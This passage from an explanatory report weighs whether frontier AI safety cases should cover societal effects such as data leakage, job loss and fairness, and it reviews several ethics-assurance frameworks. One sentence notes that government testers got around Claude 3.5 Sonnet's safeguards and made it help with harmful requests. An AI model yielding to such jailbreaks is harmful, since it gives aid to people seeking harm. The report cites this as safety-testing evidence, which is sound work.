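*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a detailed template, called PRAISE, for an ethics case. Its top claim is that the use of a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and in its intended context. A use counts as acceptable if nobody it affects could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

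The writer first lists the affected groups, then fills in three tables showing each group's benefits, its remaining risks, and any limits on its members' autonomy (their ability to act on their own reasons). Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robo-taxi service running from a city's main railway station. Passengers might get cheaper travel but lose some privacy. Pedestrians might breathe cleaner air but appear on the cars' cameras. Human taxi drivers might lose work without getting any benefit in return.

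The next step is to compare the groups. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must get more benefit or some compensation. The service also shouldn't entrench existing inequalities, as it might if disabled passengers couldn't use it. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the remaining issues. They go back and forth between general principles and their judgements about the case, proposing adjustments until everyone can accept the result. For the robo-taxis, they might agree on retraining for the drivers, public air quality data, and a review of the service if air quality falls below an agreed level.

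Canada's questionnaire lets good scores offset bad ones, but under PRAISE, cheaper rides for a million passengers can't make up for losses to drivers who gain nothing. The drawback is that the final step depends on who takes part. Porter and colleagues worry that powerful participants could dominate it, and recommend including an independent person, such as an ethicist.

The PRAISE paper applies its template only to imaginary taxis. It says the main practical limitation is that nobody has settled how to measure many of the entries in the template's tables. A frontier model would add another problem. It would be used almost everywhere, so the list of affected groups would include nearly everyone, and a graduate who can't find a first job might reasonably reject the release. The company could reply that she also gets free use of a very good chatbot. PRAISE would make the company state that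 openly, which is useful, but it has no formula for deciding whether the chatbot makes up for her loss.

Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, describe a more open method, in which the writer chooses the top claim, such as that a system is fair or explainable enough, and builds the supporting argument throughout the project. Burr and Leslie rely on deliberation with affected people to weigh benefits and harms, partly to guard against "ethics washing", or looking ethical for show. They also complain that audits and similar checks tend to come too late to shape a system's development.

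The published applications of this kind of method cover much narrower systems than a frontier model. In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) used a later version to argue for the fairness of software that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) built their own kind of ethics case for software that shortlists job applicants. In both applications, the writer knows what the software is for and roughly whom it will affect.

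Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to join the ethical and technical arguments. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. They put an ethics argument adapted from PRAISE at the top, so the same comparison covers benefits and harms to different groups. The ethics argument's central claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on autonomy are equitable across everyone affected. The next level of argument covers each system that uses AI, such as a car or a hospital service, and the level below that covers the models inside those systems.

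One of their examples, from a hospital, shows why the connection between levels can matter. A team had trained a model to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model recommended a sudden large change of dose in 35 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for clinicians treating the same patients. Sudden changes can cause serious harm, so the team added a penalty for them to the model's training and changed the information it received. The rate fell to 8 percent. A reader can follow this argument from a danger to patients to a specific penalty in training, which is hard to imagine doing for the quality of public debate.

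For a general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues suggest claiming that its capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes, and they insist that the writer define "unacceptable". They don't build a full case for a frontier model. As an example of possible evidence, they describe joint tests by the UK and US AI safety institutes, in which testers could get around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and make it help with harmful requests. They end by calling for case studies, and no complete ethics case for a frontier model seems to have appeared since.

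### Four tests for a societal effect

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI*, a safety case needs objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. An effect that can't supply these doesn't fit into one, however important it is. Four questions help to sort the effects that fit from those that don't:

- Can anyone measure the effect before release?
- Can anyone attribute it to this model?
- Can the developer reduce it?
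- Is there an agreed limit to judge it against?

These tests, and the answers below for two examples, are this reference's own analysis and not an established method.

| Test | Leakage of personal data | Loss of entry-level jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Measure before release | Yes, for known ways of extracting data | No, only which tasks the model can do |
| Attribute to this model | Mostly | No |
| Reduce | Yes | A little |
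| Agreed limit | Not yet | No |

Suppose the worry is that the model will repeat private phone numbers from its training data. Testers make n separate attempts to extract one, and none succeeds. If each attempt really has a chance p of success, the chance of seeing no leaks at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5 percent gives a p of about 3/n. After 30,000 attempts without a leak, the company could say with 95 percent confidence that the leak rate is below 1 in 10,000. Even then, 10 million similar requests a day could produce up to 1,000 leaks. The estimated rate also applies only to the methods the testers tried.

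To check where a leak came from, the company could plant invented names and numbers in the training data. If the model repeats one, that item must have come from the training data. Real numbers are a bit harder to trace, since a model that can search the web may have looked them up. To reduce leaks, the company can remove personal records and retrain the model, or block answers that contain them.

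There is still no set limit on how much risk of privacy invasion is tolerable, and Porter and colleagues list this among their open questions. Once someone sets a limit, a claim about leakage could go directly into a safety case. Until then, the company could pick its own limit and publish it with the result.

A safety case is much harder to make for the loss of entry-level jobs. Before release, testers can find out whether the model does a trainee's tasks, but not whether employers will hire fewer trainees. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall in junior hiring comes from AI, let alone from one company's model. The developer could delay a version that works without supervision, or design the product to coach beginners, but employers decide whom to hire and can buy from a competitor. There is also no agreed number of lost jobs that would make a release unacceptable.

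The company could still include a more modest claim, such as "Every quarter, we will publish how people in 50 occupations use the model and how often they hand over whole tasks." Keeping this commitment is fully under the company's control, and anyone can check whether it did. Publishing the data wouldn't show that the jobs are safe, and the company should say so in the safety case.

An effect that fails a test needs something other than an ordinary claim in the safety case, and the test it fails suggests what. If nobody can measure the effect before release, someone should monitor it afterwards. If nobody can separate one model's contribution, several companies may have to pool their data. If the developer can do little about the effect, disclosure can at least inform people who can do more, much as the county learned about wood smoke from the ski resort's impact statement.

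The answers can also change with effort. A year-long trial in 200 schools would let the company measure the effect on essays before general release and largely attribute it to its own product. The main obstacles to such a trial are cost and delay.

### What favours inclusion

Harms far below the threshold for a catastrophe can still add up, as in the earlier example of slightly bad financial advice to millions of people. They can also add up across models if each new model is compared only with the last one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that many developers now judge marginal risk, meaning the difference a model makes relative to a baseline. But the baseline varies, and may be the company's own previous model, a competitor's model, or an earlier state of the world. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk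 rises without anyone noticing.

Suppose a certain harm affects 100 people per million users each year, and a company accepts any new model that increases the harm by at most 5 percent over the previous model. After ten releases, the harm could affect 163 people per million, even though every release passed. A principle in European transport regulation would prevent this increase by requiring a new system to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

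This is a good reason to count small harms, but a weaker reason to include them in each company's safety case. As with jobs, each company could truthfully call its own contribution small. Someone therefore has to add up the contributions and compare the total with a fixed baseline, which no single developer can do.

The argument from data is stronger. Ziosi and colleagues divide the information available after release into three kinds: where organisations use a model, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm results. Outsiders can collect some of the information about harm, for instance from incident reports, but they depend on developers and the companies that build the applications for much of the information about use. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure is limited overall.

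A labour economist can survey accounting firms about hiring, but she can't see how many accountants switched last spring from asking the model for advice to having it prepare the whole tax return. If the developer never publishes that data, she may need years to infer the change from employment figures, and she may get it wrong.

The data would become public even without a pass mark if the company had to publish certain figures, good or bad, before it could release a model. Publication would have to be mandatory because developers' voluntary reports on environmental impact became much less detailed after 2022, and a company can drop a voluntary report on jobs just as easily.

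### What counts against it

One worry is that societal claims would draw attention away from disasters. The fragment of a cyber safety case in the previous section reached 95 percent confidence with seven strong components. If the company added an independent claim about pupils' writing, with 60 percent confidence, overall confidence would fall to 57 percent. Senior staff would then see a number that mostly reflected doubt about pupils' writing, not the risk of cyberattacks.

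A separate ethics case solves this arithmetic problem, but someone still has to write it. The essay *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* reports that experts disagree about whether even ordinary safety cases will do much for frontier AI. Sceptics point out that safety cases are costly to produce and enforce, and may have little effect on less responsible companies. An ethics case would add to the cost, and the companies that most need one may be the least likely to take it seriously.

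There isn't much evidence that a wider scope makes companies less careful about disasters. METR's comparison of safety policies provides weak evidence of this, from only two companies. The low scores in Stelling and colleagues' study suggest that a narrow scope doesn't guarantee careful work either.

Some people would leave these effects out. *Astra* (2026), which proposes an AI safety framework and is unrelated to OpenAI's model of that name, excludes job disruption, digital addiction and the weakening of people's thinking skills from its technical scope. It counts them among the gravest threats from AI, but calls them "ill-defined, systemic" problems that technical work alone can't solve.

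This seems about right for jobs but less convincing for addiction, because the developer decides whether a chatbot flatters people, remembers their secrets and messages them when they haven't logged in for two days. The developer can change all of these and measure the effect. Putting both effects in one category hides that a developer can do a lot about addiction but very little about jobs.

A more serious objection is that companies would fill their safety cases with claims that no result could disprove, such as "The model benefits society overall." Such a claim would look more credible at the top of a safety case diagram than in a press release. The Nimrod's "paper safety" shows that a safety case can go wrong even when the danger is as concrete as a fire. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that people adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that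 it works. Adding claims about society would make the method harder to use well.

A rule could help by requiring each claim to name a group, a measure, a date and a result that would prove it wrong. The claim about essays after a year would meet this requirement, but "Pupils will benefit" would not. Writers probably won't be this specific without such a rule, judging by how many predictions in UK environmental statements could not be checked.

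The remaining objection is that companies would be making political judgements, and better measurement doesn't remove it. Kaas and colleagues describe a dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that it was biased because it wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Others replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

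Both can be true at once. Take two invented groups of 100 people, in which 50 and 30 people go on to reoffend:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 75, of whom 45 reoffend (60%) | 25, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 25, of whom 5 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| Did not reoffend, but labelled high risk | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

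The labels mean the same thing in both groups, so by one standard the software is fair. But an innocent person in Group 1 is about four times as likely to get the wrong label as one in the other group. The developer can't tell from the numbers in the table alone whether the software is fair enough to use, because that depends on which kind of unfairness people mind more.

A company that leaves fairness out of the review still makes a choice about it when it releases the software, and nobody else finds out what it chose. The company doesn't have the authority to declare that choice acceptable on everyone's behalf, but it could publish both error rates and let someone who has that authority set the limit.

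### Who should set the limit

Some industries already have numerical limits on acceptable risk, according to Ziosi and colleagues. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely must have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Under a common principle, the operator must reduce risks between those levels as far as is reasonably practicable.

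Frontier AI has nothing like this. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do a certain thing. Ziosi and colleagues consider these thresholds a poor fit for risks that performance tests don't reveal, such as risks to fundamental rights. They cite one group of researchers that proposes thresholds for discrimination and socioeconomic harm, and another that doubts such harms can be described well in risk management terms.

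For leaked phone numbers, the nuclear model could work quite well. To use illustrative numbers, a regulator might forbid release above 1 leak in 10,000 attempts, accept anything below 1 in 10 million, and make companies with rates in between fix whatever they reasonably could. Showing that the rate was below the lower limit would take about 30 million attempts without a leak, but a company can automate them. The regulator would also have to specify the methods of attack, or companies would choose easy ones.

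No such scale would work for jobs. Almost everyone agrees that a death in a nuclear accident is bad, but the technology that removes jobs can also help people. When a translation agency starts using machine translation and stops hiring beginners, some graduates lose their way into a career, while a refugee who could never afford a translator can use the same technology to read her letters from the council. Setting a limit on lost jobs would therefore mean deciding whose interests come first. It would also ignore the best remedies, such as training and subsidised first jobs, which a government can fund at a level that a developer can't.

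Ziosi and colleagues think developers' safety and policy teams, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public should work on acceptance criteria. They also cite proposals for panels drawn from different interests. Their list of contributors omits regulators and legislatures, which is odd because somebody has to turn a panel's advice into a rule that binds companies that disagree with it.

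The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to who controls the technology, who has the information and who can respond. By that standard, developers should measure leakage and publish how people use their models, standards bodies should define the tests, and a data protection regulator should set the limit. Elected governments should make the decisions about jobs.

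Governments are an imperfect choice to set these limits. NSF changed what counted as a broader impact within months of a change of administration, and a government that sets limits on harm to public debate may do so mainly to protect itself. Many governments also aren't ready for the work. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for things like reporting AI incidents and near misses. So for a while, companies will choose many of the limits themselves. They could at least publish each limit before running the test and name the person who chose it.

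### Reopening a release decision

The World Internet Conference recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for effects that build up slowly, as it expects in employment and education. It recommends tests and thresholds before deployment where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse. This is close to the result of the four tests, although a slow effect can also be hard to reverse, as when pupils never learn to write a paragraph and can't easily learn it at 25.

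Suppose the company promises to reconsider if hiring of young workers in any of 20 exposed occupations drops well below hiring in similar jobs. Figures like these jump around. If each occupation had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each quarter, and the alarms were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰

or 64 percent. The company would be reopening its decision most quarters for no reason, and staff would soon stop paying attention. If it required the same occupation to raise the alarm two quarters in a row, the chance for any given pair of quarters would fall to about 5 percent. In practice it would be higher, because a bad quarter often follows another bad one. The company would also learn about a real problem three months later.

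An alarm should therefore trigger an inquiry rather than automatic withdrawal of the model. Someone would have to check whether firms were replacing beginners with the model or just cutting costs, and the company's usage data would help. If the model seemed to be the cause, the company could change how the product works or what it costs. Withdrawing the model would probably achieve little if customers could switch to another one.

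The essays are easier, because the company controls what school accounts can do. It could promise that if pupils who use the model get clearly lower marks in a school trial, it will switch off the feature that writes whole drafts until it finds out why. The manager could write that condition on her page by Wednesday night, provided someone above her agreed to be bound by it.

None of this works for a model that people can download, because the company can't switch off a feature on other people's computers. The company has to apply any limits to such a model before Thursday.
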